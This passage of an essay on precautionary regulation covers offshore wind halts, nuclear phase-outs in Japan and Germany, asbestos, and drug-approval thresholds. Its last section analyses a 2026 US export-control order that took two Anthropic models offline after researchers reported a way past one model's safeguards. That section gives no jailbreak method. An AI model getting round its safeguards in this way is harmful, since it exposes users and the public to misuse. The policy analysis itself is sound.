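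BOEM defended the halt in construction by telling the Virginia court that safeguards might be easier to add before the project was finished. That is plausible for a half-built wind farm, but much less so for Vineyard Wind, which had only one turbine left to install. The courts also found that BOEM had not explained why it was reversing years of consultation with the military, or why work couldn't continue while it studied the problem, according to Jones Day's *Offshore Wind Projects Find Success in U.S. Courts* (2026). These are failures under *State Farm*, and BOEM might have won with a detailed case for each site, but its letters to the five projects were almost identical.

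None of the judges decided whether BOEM had the power to suspend the projects. Dominion, the Virginia developer, argued that the offshore leasing statute allows security suspensions only during a war or national emergency, and only if the defence secretary recommends them. The government replied that Congress was unlikely to have let it cancel a lease for security reasons without also letting it suspend one. Under *Loper Bright*, a court would have to choose between these readings itself.

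The government argued that the developers' harm was not irreparable, because their losses were only financial and they might recover them later by suing for breach of contract. Revolution Wind was losing about $1.44 million a day and had lost roughly $30 million by the time Lamberth ruled. It also needed at least 41 days to install its remaining turbines, and a specialised ship had to leave on 22 February, 41 days after the ruling. Sunrise Wind reported losing $2.5 million a day, according to JURIST's *US judge allows wind-power project off New York coast to progress* (2026), which comes to about $105 million over six weeks. Walker's *Order* (2026) required Dominion to post a bond of just $100 to compensate the government if the injunction turned out to be wrong.

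The government appealed none of the five injunctions. Tony Irish, a former Interior Department lawyer, told Grist that he would have expected an appeal if the halt orders had truly rested on national security. Storrow and Brugger (2026) report in *DOJ declines to appeal injunction favoring Revolution Wind* that an appeal would have endangered negotiations in Congress over a permitting law, which could also explain the decision not to appeal.

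The government then changed its approach and asked courts to return its own approvals so that it could reconsider them. In August 2026 a court allowed this for Atlantic Shores, a proposed New Jersey project (Zhang, 2026, *Trump admin to reconsider permits for Atlantic Shores wind project*). In October the government made the same request for Revolution Wind, whose last turbine was already standing (The Maritime Executive, 2026, *Trump Administration Asks Court to Let It Re-Evaluate Revolution Wind's COP*). The project reached full operation that month, and Lamberth had not ruled on the request when Moritz's *Offshore Revolution Wind development is now fully operational* appeared in November.

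### Why a refusal to halt is harder to challenge

Someone who sues to make an agency halt a product faces obstacles that the product's maker does not. The first is standing, the requirement to show a personal injury. A company whose product is halted can point to lost sales. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court held that doctors who wanted tighter limits on the abortion drug mifepristone lacked standing because they neither prescribed nor used it. When a risk is uncertain, future victims often don't know that they will be harmed, so they have difficulty showing an injury.

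Courts also presume that they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners sentenced to death had asked the FDA to stop states from executing people with drugs it hadn't approved for that purpose. The FDA declined, and the Supreme Court held that such decisions are generally left to the agency. The Court reasoned that agencies have limited staff, and that an agency that doesn't act isn't using its coercive power against anyone's liberty or property. That is true, but a product the agency chooses not to act against may still injure people.

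Congress can overcome the presumption by giving an agency a definite duty. The Ninth Circuit could order the EPA to act on chlorpyrifos because the statute allowed residues in food only if the agency found them safe. Deadlines also help. The law gives the Pentagon 75 days for a preliminary review of how wind turbines on land would affect military operations (The Maritime Executive, *Judge Orders US Defense Department to Resume Review of Wind Energy Projects*, 2026). The Pentagon had stopped these reviews, which stalled more than 155 projects (Brown, *Judge orders Pentagon to resume wind energy project reviews*). In August 2026 a judge in Oregon ordered it to resume them. By November the Pentagon said it had complied, but the developers disagreed (The National Law Review, *DOD Says Wind Project Reviews Have Resumed*, 2026).

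Most emergency powers impose no such deadline. A passenger who had asked a court in December 2018 to make the FAA ground the 737 MAX would almost certainly have lost. An agency's decision to withdraw an existing protection is easier to challenge than its failure to create one, because the Supreme Court in *State Farm* reviewed the rescission of a rule as strictly as it would review a new rule.

This difference gives agencies a reason to wait. In the earlier formula, halting had the lower expected loss when the probability of harm, *p*, was above *F* / (*F* + *M*), where *F* is the loss from a false alarm and *M* the loss from a missed danger. Suppose the agency also expects every halt to cost it *L* in litigation, while allowing the product brings no lawsuit. Halting is then better for the agency only if:

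*p* > (*F* + *L*) / (*F* + *M*)

If *F* is 1, *M* is 19 and *L* is 1, the threshold rises from 5 to 10 per cent. If courts would also overturn half of all halts, the agency pays for two lawsuits for each halt that lasts, and the threshold becomes 15 per cent. An agency can reduce the risk of being overturned by collecting more evidence first, but the product stays on sale in the meantime. It may also prefer to negotiate a voluntary withdrawal, which nobody is likely to challenge.

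Officials may fear the hearings and headlines that follow a crash more than a lawsuit, which can push them toward a halt. Strict review is important because without it, a government could shut down any industry it disliked by citing a secret danger. WorkBoat's *Trump administration declares pause on offshore wind leases* reports that in an earlier case over a general freeze on wind approvals, government lawyers conceded that the only factor the government had considered was the president's direction.

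Congress has since made it riskier for agencies to halt energy projects. A law that President Trump signed on 3 December 2026 generally forbids agencies to suspend or revoke the permits of fully approved projects, according to offshoreWIND.biz's *Trump Signs Permitting Reform Law Introducing New Protections for US Offshore Wind* (2026). An agency may still act against an immediate, specific and substantial harm if it has new information, tailors the measure narrowly and shares its evidence with the permit holder in writing. The agency must show that an exception applies. If it can't, a court can restore the permit and award the costs of the delay, with further damages if the agency acted in bad faith.

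The December 2025 orders would probably have failed that test. A well-founded order against a serious danger might also fail it if the danger is slow or hard to specify, as uncertain risks often are. People whom an agency fails to protect have no comparable remedy, because federal law generally bars damages claims over officials' discretionary decisions.

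## What past halts have cost and prevented

Harm prevented by a halt leaves no record, because a product that has been taken off the market injures nobody, whether it was deadly or harmless. For example, nobody can identify the passengers who would have died in a third 737 MAX crash. False alarms are hard to detect for much the same reason, since a product that people have stopped using produces no further evidence that it is safe. The costs of a halt are easier to see because someone usually has to pay them. Missed dangers leave the clearest record, though it may take decades to appear.

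To find out what a halt achieved, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. They can compare places that the halt affected to different degrees, or model a world without it. Nuclear power suits both methods because Japan and Germany closed reactors after the March 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and both countries keep detailed records of electricity and deaths.

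### Japan's reactors and cold weather

By May 2012 every reactor in Japan had stopped, although two ran again for about a year. Utilities burned imported fossil fuels instead and raised electricity prices, by as much as 38 per cent in some regions. Prices rose less in regions that had relied less on nuclear power. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, used those differences to estimate the effects of the higher prices, and found that people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather.

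They estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities, which hold 28 per cent of the population, and concluded that ending nuclear production had contributed to more deaths than the accident itself. One projection put eventual deaths from the accident's radiation at about 130, and roughly 1,230 people died as a result of the evacuation. Together, these slightly exceed the estimate for the 21 cities, so the conclusion depends on additional deaths in the rest of the country, which are likely but which the study did not measure. The abstract of the journal version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021), keeps the finding about cold weather but drops the comparison with the accident.

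In the same period, the government also asked people to save electricity and set different targets for each region. He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, compared regions by those targets and found that the campaigns increased deaths mainly on very hot days, when people used less air conditioning. Both studies support the view that using less electricity caused deaths. But prices and campaigns changed in the same years, so it is hard to say how many deaths each caused. Precaution also doesn't account for all of the price increase, because some reactors were too badly damaged to restart and imported oil and gas were expensive in those years anyway.

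Comparing the shutdown with the Fukushima accident is also misleading, because closing the other reactors could only prevent a future accident. Japan's reactors had run for roughly 1,500 reactor-years by 2011, with one accident on this scale. At that rate, 50 reactors running for another four years would have had about a 1 in 8 chance of a second such accident, and an expected toll of fewer than 200 deaths. One accident is a very poor basis for a rate, but even if the true rate were five times as high, the expected toll would still be below 1,280. This comparison counts only deaths, not the homes and farmland that another accident would have made unusable or the cost of the imported fuel.

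### Germany's nuclear phase-out

Before the Fukushima accident, Germany had 17 reactors, which supplied about a quarter of its electricity. It took eight offline almost immediately after the accident and never restarted them, closed two more by the end of 2017 and shut the last three in April 2023. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) studies the first ten closures.

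They trained a machine-learning model on records from 2010 to 2017, including electricity demand, weather, fuel prices and power station characteristics. The model predicted each station's hourly output with and without the closures. They then converted the difference in output into extra pollution, and the pollution into deaths, using earlier estimates of the damage done by about 400 large European coal plants.

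Winters, in *The Unintended Consequences*, sets out the yearly averages in figures that match the study's. One terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours.

| Source | With the phase-out (TWh) | Without it (TWh) | Extra deaths a year from the phase-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 86.2 | 139.4 | – |
| Hard coal | 118.3 | 89.8 | 905 |
| Lignite (brown coal) | 160.4 | 154.3 | 155 |
| Gas | 39.8 | 31.6 | 73 |
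| Oil | 11.1 | 10.7 | 9 |
| Renewables and others | 175.8 | 175.8 | – |
| Net exports | 17.2 | 27.4 | – |

Hard coal alone replaced more than half of the lost nuclear output. Each year, the phase-out caused over 1,100 deaths and cost about $12.2 billion. The deaths, valued at $7.9 million each, accounted for $8.7 billion of that. Most of the rest was climate damage and the higher cost of running fossil-fuel plants.

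The dollar estimate is uncertain. When Jarvis and colleagues estimated pollution from air monitors near the power stations instead of from reported emissions, the cost of the deaths fell to $4.3 billion. Valuing each life at a much lower $3 million reduced the total cost to $6.4 billion. The estimate of climate damage may also be too high, because the European Union caps emissions from power stations, so extra emissions in Germany may partly displace emissions elsewhere. The journal version, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, 2022), gives a range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

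Critics of the claim that the phase-out led to more coal use make two main arguments. Kunze and Lehmann, in *The myth of the dark side of Germany's Energiewende*, argue that coal use and emissions rose in spite of Germany's energy transition, not because of it. Cheap coal and carbon permits did favour coal in those years, which helps explain why coal replaced the lost nuclear power. But the model uses the same fuel prices in both scenarios, so cheap coal doesn't explain the difference between them. Ramana and Delumeau (2020) call the link to coal misleading because Germany cut coal and nuclear output together while renewables grew. The study is compatible with this, since coal output could have fallen further if the reactors had stayed open.

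The second argument is harder to answer. In the table, renewable output is assumed to be the same with and without the phase-out. Energy Transition's *Renewables replace nuclear and lower emissions simultaneously* (2019), published before the study, objects to treating renewables as something Germany would have built anyway. Germans had argued a decade earlier that few would be built if the reactors kept running. Jarvis and colleagues tested a milder version of this, in which the phase-out encouraged enough new renewables to reduce fossil-fuel output by about 5 TWh a year, and the net cost fell from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion. If every further terawatt-hour saved as much, the phase-out would have had to add some 34 TWh a year of renewable power to pay for itself, nearly a fifth of the "renewables and others" row. That's not impossible, but the critics would need to show that the reactors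 were holding back that much wind and solar power.

Other estimates of the deaths vary widely. The preprint *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* gives a total of 5,800 avoidable deaths. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), a report by the campaign group WePlanet, gives 24,000 up to March 2026, assuming that fossil fuels replaced all the lost nuclear power. At 1,100 a year, the total over the same 15 years would be about 16,500.

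What did Germany get for this? It avoided some nuclear waste and some risk of an accident. Jarvis and colleagues value both together at $0.2 billion a year, or $2 billion if the usual estimates are ten times too low. They also calculated how likely an accident would have to be for the phase-out to break even. Without it, they assume, the reactors would have closed by 2032. Over 21 years, $12 billion a year comes to about $250 billion, while high estimates put the cost of the Fukushima accident at $750 billion:

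250 / 750 ≈ 0.33

The phase-out would therefore be worth its cost only if Germany otherwise had a one in three chance of a Fukushima-scale accident by 2032. With the journal version's lower costs, the same calculation gives roughly 10 to 25 per cent. A German accident might do more damage, since much of Fukushima's fallout blew out to sea and western Germany is densely populated. These are still very high probabilities for a country that had run reactors for half a century without such an accident. The phase-out probably caused more deaths than it prevented, although the researchers concede that a sufficiently risk-averse government might still choose it. In a 2015 survey, 81 per cent of Germans supported it. Deschenes (2022) suggests in *Out of phase* that people can picture a nuclear accident but can rarely trace a death from air pollution to a particular power station.

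### Asbestos and the cost of delay

The European Environment Agency collected cases of the opposite mistake, acting too late, in *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), and asbestos is among the best documented. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was harming workers. In 1906 a French inspector recorded about 50 deaths at an asbestos textile factory. In 1930 a British government study found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in two-thirds of the long-term workers at a factory in Rochdale.

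Britain introduced dust controls the next year, but they covered only factories that made asbestos products, not the builders and insulation workers who cut and fitted those products. Richard Doll showed in 1955 that asbestos workers had a high risk of lung cancer. Around 1960, doctors in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, including in people who had only lived near the mines. Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999.

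The agency cites a Dutch calculation of the effects of the delay. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. A ban in 1965, when the link to mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, would have prevented about 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected between 1969 and 2030 and saved €19 billion in building and compensation costs. This is a fair test of precaution because regulators in 1965 would have had to act on a suspicion. Mesothelioma usually appears 30 years or more after exposure, so most of the victims were not yet ill. The calculation relies on forecasts of deaths and assumes that builders had decent alternatives in 1965.

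Asbestos shows how much harm a delay in restricting a substance can do, but not how often delay is a mistake, because the agency looked for unheeded warnings that later proved right. An inspector in 1898 presumably saw many kinds of dust that looked unhealthy, and historians have had little reason to write about the ones that turned out to be harmless.

### What takes the place of a halted product

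The nuclear and asbestos studies seem to point in opposite directions, but the difference lies largely in the substitutes:

net harm prevented = harm from the halted product − extra harm from whatever replaces it

Builders could replace most asbestos with materials such as glass fibre and mineral wool, which are much less dangerous. German power companies replaced low-risk nuclear power mostly with coal. In Japan, people made up for part of the lost electricity by using less, which meant colder homes in winter and hotter ones in summer.

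The number of deaths caused by Germany's nuclear phase-out depends on what replaced the lost power. Hard coal caused about 32 deaths per terawatt-hour, and gas about 9. If hard coal had replaced all 53 terawatt-hours of lost nuclear output, the phase-out would have caused about 1,700 deaths a year. Gas would have caused about 490, and wind and solar almost none. The reactors and their accident risk are the same in every case, so a regulator who studied only the reactors could not have distinguished between these outcomes.

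After a sudden halt, people tend to turn to whatever substitute has spare capacity, even if something better would be available later. The existing coal plants could produce more within hours, while a wind farm takes years to plan and build. The vaccine pause of 2021 did less harm than it might have because two other vaccines were already in clinics. Several years' notice would allow better substitutes to develop, but it would also leave the suspected danger in use, which is tolerable for a reactor that is probably safe but much less so for an aircraft that may crash soon.

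### How many alarms were false

Critics of precaution have published lists of health and environmental scares that they consider groundless. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner checked 88 of these cases in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), a chapter in the European Environment Agency's second volume of *Late lessons*. They found only four regulatory false alarms, which they defined as cases where a government had acted and later evidence showed that the action had been unnecessary.

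One was the American swine flu campaign of 1976, in which the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came, and the vaccine paralysed some of them. Another was saccharin, a sweetener that caused bladder tumours in rats. The United States removed its warning label in 2000, after researchers found that the tumours arose in a way that doesn't apply to people. The other two were restrictions on irradiated food and the response to a fungal disease of American maize.

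Hansen and Tickner put most of the remaining 84 cases into four groups. In some, the risk was real after all. In others, scientists still disagreed. Some alarms had never led to regulation, so they could not be regulatory mistakes. In the fourth group, a measure reduced one risk but increased another.

This is good evidence that the critics' lists are unreliable. But 4 in 88 can't be taken as the rate of false alarms among all precautionary measures, because the cases came from published complaints, not a random sample of regulations. The disputed group probably also contains false alarms that nobody can confirm. If a government bans a safe chemical, companies stop selling it and have little reason to pay for studies that would show it is safe. The definition of a false alarm is also narrow enough to exclude Germany's phase-out, because reactors carry a real risk, even if closing them did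 more harm than good.

### Whether one standard of proof suits every case

Researchers can study the two kinds of mistake more directly in medicine, because they can calculate how often a given trial design will lead to each. By convention, a new drug passes a trial only if a useless drug would have at most a 2.5 per cent chance of doing as well by luck. Raising that threshold lets more useless drugs through but rejects fewer good ones. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat asked which threshold would harm patients least.

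They assigned a number to the harm from each mistake. Approving a useless drug exposes patients to side effects without any benefit, while rejecting a good one denies them a treatment that could have helped. They based the second number on American data about how much death and disability each disease causes, then looked for the trial design with the lowest expected harm.

As an invented example, suppose half of all candidate drugs are effective, and a trial at the usual threshold wrongly approves 2.5 per cent of the ineffective drugs and wrongly rejects 29 per cent of the effective ones. Suppose also that for a deadly disease, rejecting an effective drug causes a loss of 10 units and approving an ineffective one causes a loss of 1, while for a mild disease these values are reversed. The expected loss per candidate drug is half the wrongful rejection rate times the loss from a wrongful rejection,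 plus half the wrongful approval rate times the loss from a wrongful approval.

| Useless drugs approved | Good drugs rejected | Expected loss, deadly disease | Expected loss, mild disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25% | 40% | 2.0 | 0.26 |
| 2.5% | 29% | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| 25% | 3% | 0.3 | 1.27 |

The loosest of these thresholds is by far the best for the deadly disease and by far the worst for the mild one.

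Isakov and colleagues' results follow the same pattern. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few effective treatments, the best threshold was between 23.9 and 27.8 per cent, about ten times the conventional 2.5 per cent. For prostate cancer, which many patients live with for years, it was between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent. A regulator that applied 2.5 per cent to both would be too strict with pancreatic cancer drugs and too lenient with prostate cancer drugs.

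The exact figures depend on assumptions that might not hold if the rule changed. If companies could get drugs approved on weaker evidence, they would have reason to submit less promising ones. In the invented example, if only one candidate in ten were effective, the expected loss for the deadly disease would be 0.26 at the 25 per cent threshold and 0.31 at 2.5 per cent, so the higher threshold would lose most of its advantage. Isakov and colleagues also leave out the money that patients and insurers would spend on useless drugs. These are reasons to doubt that 25 per cent is the right threshold for pancreatic cancer, but not reasons to use the same threshold for every disease.

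### Comparing whole systems

A country might make up for mistakes on one risk by being careful about others, so single cases are weak evidence of how cautious its regulators are overall. People often describe Europe as more precautionary than the United States, citing examples such as hormones in beef or genetically modified crops. James Hammitt, Jonathan Wiener and colleagues tested this in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2005). They listed almost 3,000 risks, chose 100 at random and, for each year from 1970 to 2004, judged which side regulated each risk more strictly.

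Averaged over the whole period, they found no significant difference in strictness between European and American rules. European rules became somewhat stricter relative to American ones after about 1990, but for most risks the most common pattern was no change. David Vogel, whose work the OECD summarises, sees a clearer reversal. He finds that American rules were stricter than European ones between 1960 and 1990, and argues that European voters later became more worried about such risks while American politicians divided along party lines. The two accounts differ partly because Vogel studied prominent disputes, where a change of policy is most likely to attract attention.

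The main strength of the comparison by Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues is its random sample, but the sample gives an obscure chemical as much weight as smoking. They also measured how strict the rules were, but not how well officials enforced them or how many people the rules protected. By that measure, a country that closed its reactors would count as more cautious about radiation, even if its power companies burned more coal to replace them.

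## The 2026 United States order that took two AI models offline

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two versions of a new AI model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Selected American organisations began to regain access to Mythos 5 in late June. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

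The controls lasted 18 days, as long as the grounding of the 737 MAX 9 in 2024. According to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, the United States had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model (*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

### Nine hours on 12 June

The government acted after learning of a reported way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the report to researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

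The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the administration spent hours early that Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw its latest model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and cited a "national security threat" without further details. David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had declined (Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). A source close to the company told Fox Business that it had never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls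 on latest AI models*).

At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, ordering it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to the models, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, made the order effective "until further notice" and did not explain why it was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). By about 10 p.m. users had lost access. Amodei had realised that the models would have to go offline and called Lutnick that night, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal (Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026)). Lutnick therefore intended a halt, although the order was written as a restriction.

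A halt this fast is easier to defend for an AI model than for most products. Anthropic's customers use its models over the internet, so the company could withdraw them in an evening and restore them almost as quickly. If officials believed attackers could soon use the reported method to do serious damage, holding a hearing first would have made little sense.

Lutnick gave no reasons for the order, and urgency doesn't explain why. The FAA explained its grounding of the 737 MAX in an order of less than two pages. Officials may have had good grounds for not publishing a weakness that attackers could use, but those grounds don't justify withholding the details from the company that had to repair it. That day Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence, although it had reviewed a report that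 it believed to be the basis of the order.

### Two accounts of the danger

The government's account comes mostly from Sacks and unnamed officials. Anthropic's comes from its own statements and people close to it, and the company had an obvious interest in getting its product back online.

| Point in dispute | Government officials | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the reported method exposed | The full cyber abilities of Mythos 5 | Nothing that required a model as capable as Mythos 5 |
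| Other companies' models | None had reached Mythos 5's level of capability | Several could produce the same results |
| The company's response | It did not take the problem seriously enough | It engaged from the start and never refused a fix |
| Evidence | The government's own assessment | The company's tests and its review of Amazon's report |

Anthropic reported that less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could reproduce what Amazon's researchers had obtained from Fable 5. If so, a halt would have prevented little harm of that kind, because an attacker who lost Fable 5 could have switched to another model. The effect of a halt depends on what people use instead, as it did when German coal plants replaced reactors.

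Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports an official's explanation for why other companies were treated differently. The official said that no other model on the market exceeded the level of capability Mythos had reached, and that any future model that did would have to go through the government before release. The two sides were therefore partly judging different things. Anthropic looked at what the method had produced so far, while the official was concerned with what the model could do if someone got further past its safeguards. Both could be right, because the same limited bypass is more serious in a more capable model.

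To settle the dispute, an independent tester would have to establish how much further a skilled attacker could have gone. Anthropic's comparison with other models doesn't show this, because it covers only the results in Amazon's report. There is better evidence from testing before the release, though this too comes from Anthropic. The company said that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had helped test the safeguards for thousands of hours and that none had found a general way around them.

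The government did not publish its evidence. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call. He pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the body that assesses models (S&P Global (2026)). A U.S. official had earlier told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear the issue needed attention. That leaves open whether the tests took place before Lutnick sent the letter. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Praise for the original safeguards would be awkward for the government, but Anthropic is the only source for it.

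It is therefore unclear whether the order averted a danger or was a false alarm. The absence of a major attack using Fable 5 in those 18 days isn't evidence either way, because nobody could use the model.

The missing evidence also made suspicions about the government's motive harder to dismiss. Anthropic was already in court with the government, which had designated it a supply-chain risk after the company sought to bar the Pentagon from using its products in autonomous weapons and surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department could have ended the speculation by explaining the threat and what the company had to do about it. Officials hostile to Anthropic could still have been right about the danger, but outsiders had no way to check.

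### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Kessler's part of the department, can send such a letter to tell an individual company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies at once, without public notice or comment. The power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations. BIS had used these letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

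The letter rests on two provisions, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The first, a regulation, covers military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. Lutnick applied it to foreign nationals of every country without identifying any military-intelligence use, so even a Canadian programmer needed a licence. The second, in the statute, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether the department had first gone through the interagency and public-notice process they understood this provision to require (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). Kessler later testified that no interagency review had taken place and that an "is informed" letter does not need one.

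Export licensing also applies only to exports. Sending controlled technology abroad clearly counts, and so does releasing it to a foreign national within the United States, which is called a "deemed export" because it is treated as an export to that person's home country. The dispute is over whether typing a question to a model and reading the answer is either kind of export.

Rozenshtein considered the legal authority plausible on its face, but he found it stronger for some parts of an AI model than for others. He distinguished three things that the department might be controlling:

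- Model weights are the billions of numbers that make up a model. They fit export law best because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. But they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so controlling them would affect mainly the company's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.
- Answers from a model could be controlled technology if they contain information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. To justify a ban on all answers, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards did not reliably stop the dangerous ones.
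- Remote use of a model has the weakest basis. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted the existing law went that far.

The Harvard Law Review essay expands on the last objection. BIS explained in 2016 that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release of its technology, and that potential access is not a release. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Someone who uses Fable 5 sees neither the weights nor the source code. If using the model is not a release, the department had no authority to keep it from foreign nationals inside the United States.

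The government's best reply may be to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of this. If users can extract much of a model's ability through its answers, giving them access looks more like handing over the technology. The essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes work out a finished program's original code, yet the regulations exclude finished programs from deemed exports. This is a good argument about what the regulations say, but copying a program yields only that program, while a distilled model might be able to do many new things.

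The essay also rejects the theory about answers, because Lutnick's letter names the models and not particular outputs. It concludes that the order's legal backing was "novel and uncertain", which is closer to Rozenshtein's view than the word "plausible" suggests. Both found that the letter rested on a real statute, but doubted that the statute covered ordinary use of a model.

### A lawsuit without a ruling

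Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June. It used Fable 5 to develop its products, and some of its programmers were Canadians working from Canada. It called its loss "immediate, irreparable and existential" because AI develops so quickly that it could never catch up, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

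Legion argued that the order exceeded the department's statutory powers, as MLex reported in *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). That was probably its best argument. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a challenger can't use *State Farm* to ask a judge to strike down an order for lacking reasons. The challenger has to argue that the department went beyond its powers or violated the Constitution. In deciding whether the department went beyond its powers, a judge would decide what "export" means, under *Loper Bright*.

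Legion dropped its case once access returned, so no judge ruled on the order. No court appears to have ruled on it in any other case. Legion's lawyer said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that every company building on American AI still faced the same threat.

The offshore wind cases had shown that courts can act quickly against a halt based on secret evidence. But the first injunction in those cases came 21 days after the order, and the controls on Anthropic's models ended after 18. A government can therefore impose a short halt, get what it wants and withdraw before a judge rules. The company also has reason not to sue, since it is negotiating with the officials who can lift the halt. In this case a customer sued, while Anthropic thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter.

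### How the department lifted the controls

Lutnick's first letter contained no conditions for lifting the order. Sacks wrote the next day that the administration wanted to lift it once Anthropic had fixed the problem, and officials privately told the company that the restrictions would end when it had dealt with their security concerns (Fortune (2026)). Neither Sacks nor the officials explained how the government would judge whether Anthropic had done this. On 18 June the four House members asked for specific criteria and the name of whoever would decide.

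Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and the government eased the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for Mythos 5 and let Anthropic provide it to a list of approved organisations. He also exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure in the United States (MeriTalk). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first. Officials could check the organisations on a short list but not everyone who might use Fable 5, so Fable 5's return depended on the safeguards.

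For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests and answers that look dangerous. The company says the classifier stops the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases. Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models in a letter dated 30 June (Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). He wrote publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

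Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, share information about misuse and new safeguards, and provide computing power for government research. Lutnick had mentioned some of these commitments on 26 June, but neither side explained which, if any, were conditions for lifting the controls. The commitments go well beyond repairing one weakness. They may be sensible in their own right, but an agency that sets conditions privately during a halt can ask for more than the original danger justifies, and the company cannot easily refuse.

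### The cost to users and defenders

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Neither the company nor the government published an estimate of users' losses from the halt, so the evidence is mainly complaints from those affected.

The most prominent objection to the order was an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook. It had 54 signatures at first (Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*) and nearly 150 by 16 June (Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026)). The signatories argued that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders", who need them to find flaws in software before attackers do. They asked it to make AI policy through a democratic rule-making process, give companies time to fix problems and use only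 the minimum force necessary (Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* (2026)).

The letter's two main claims are in tension. The signatories also wrote that such models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting weaknesses, and that other models offered similar capabilities (SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*). If attackers could easily switch to another model, so could many defenders, and the halt did little good and little harm. The complaint that the halt hurt defenders is stronger for those who had built their work around Fable 5 or Mythos 5 and would lose time by switching. The signatories know the field well, so their agreement with Anthropic about other models carries some weight, but they were making an argument, not reporting test results.

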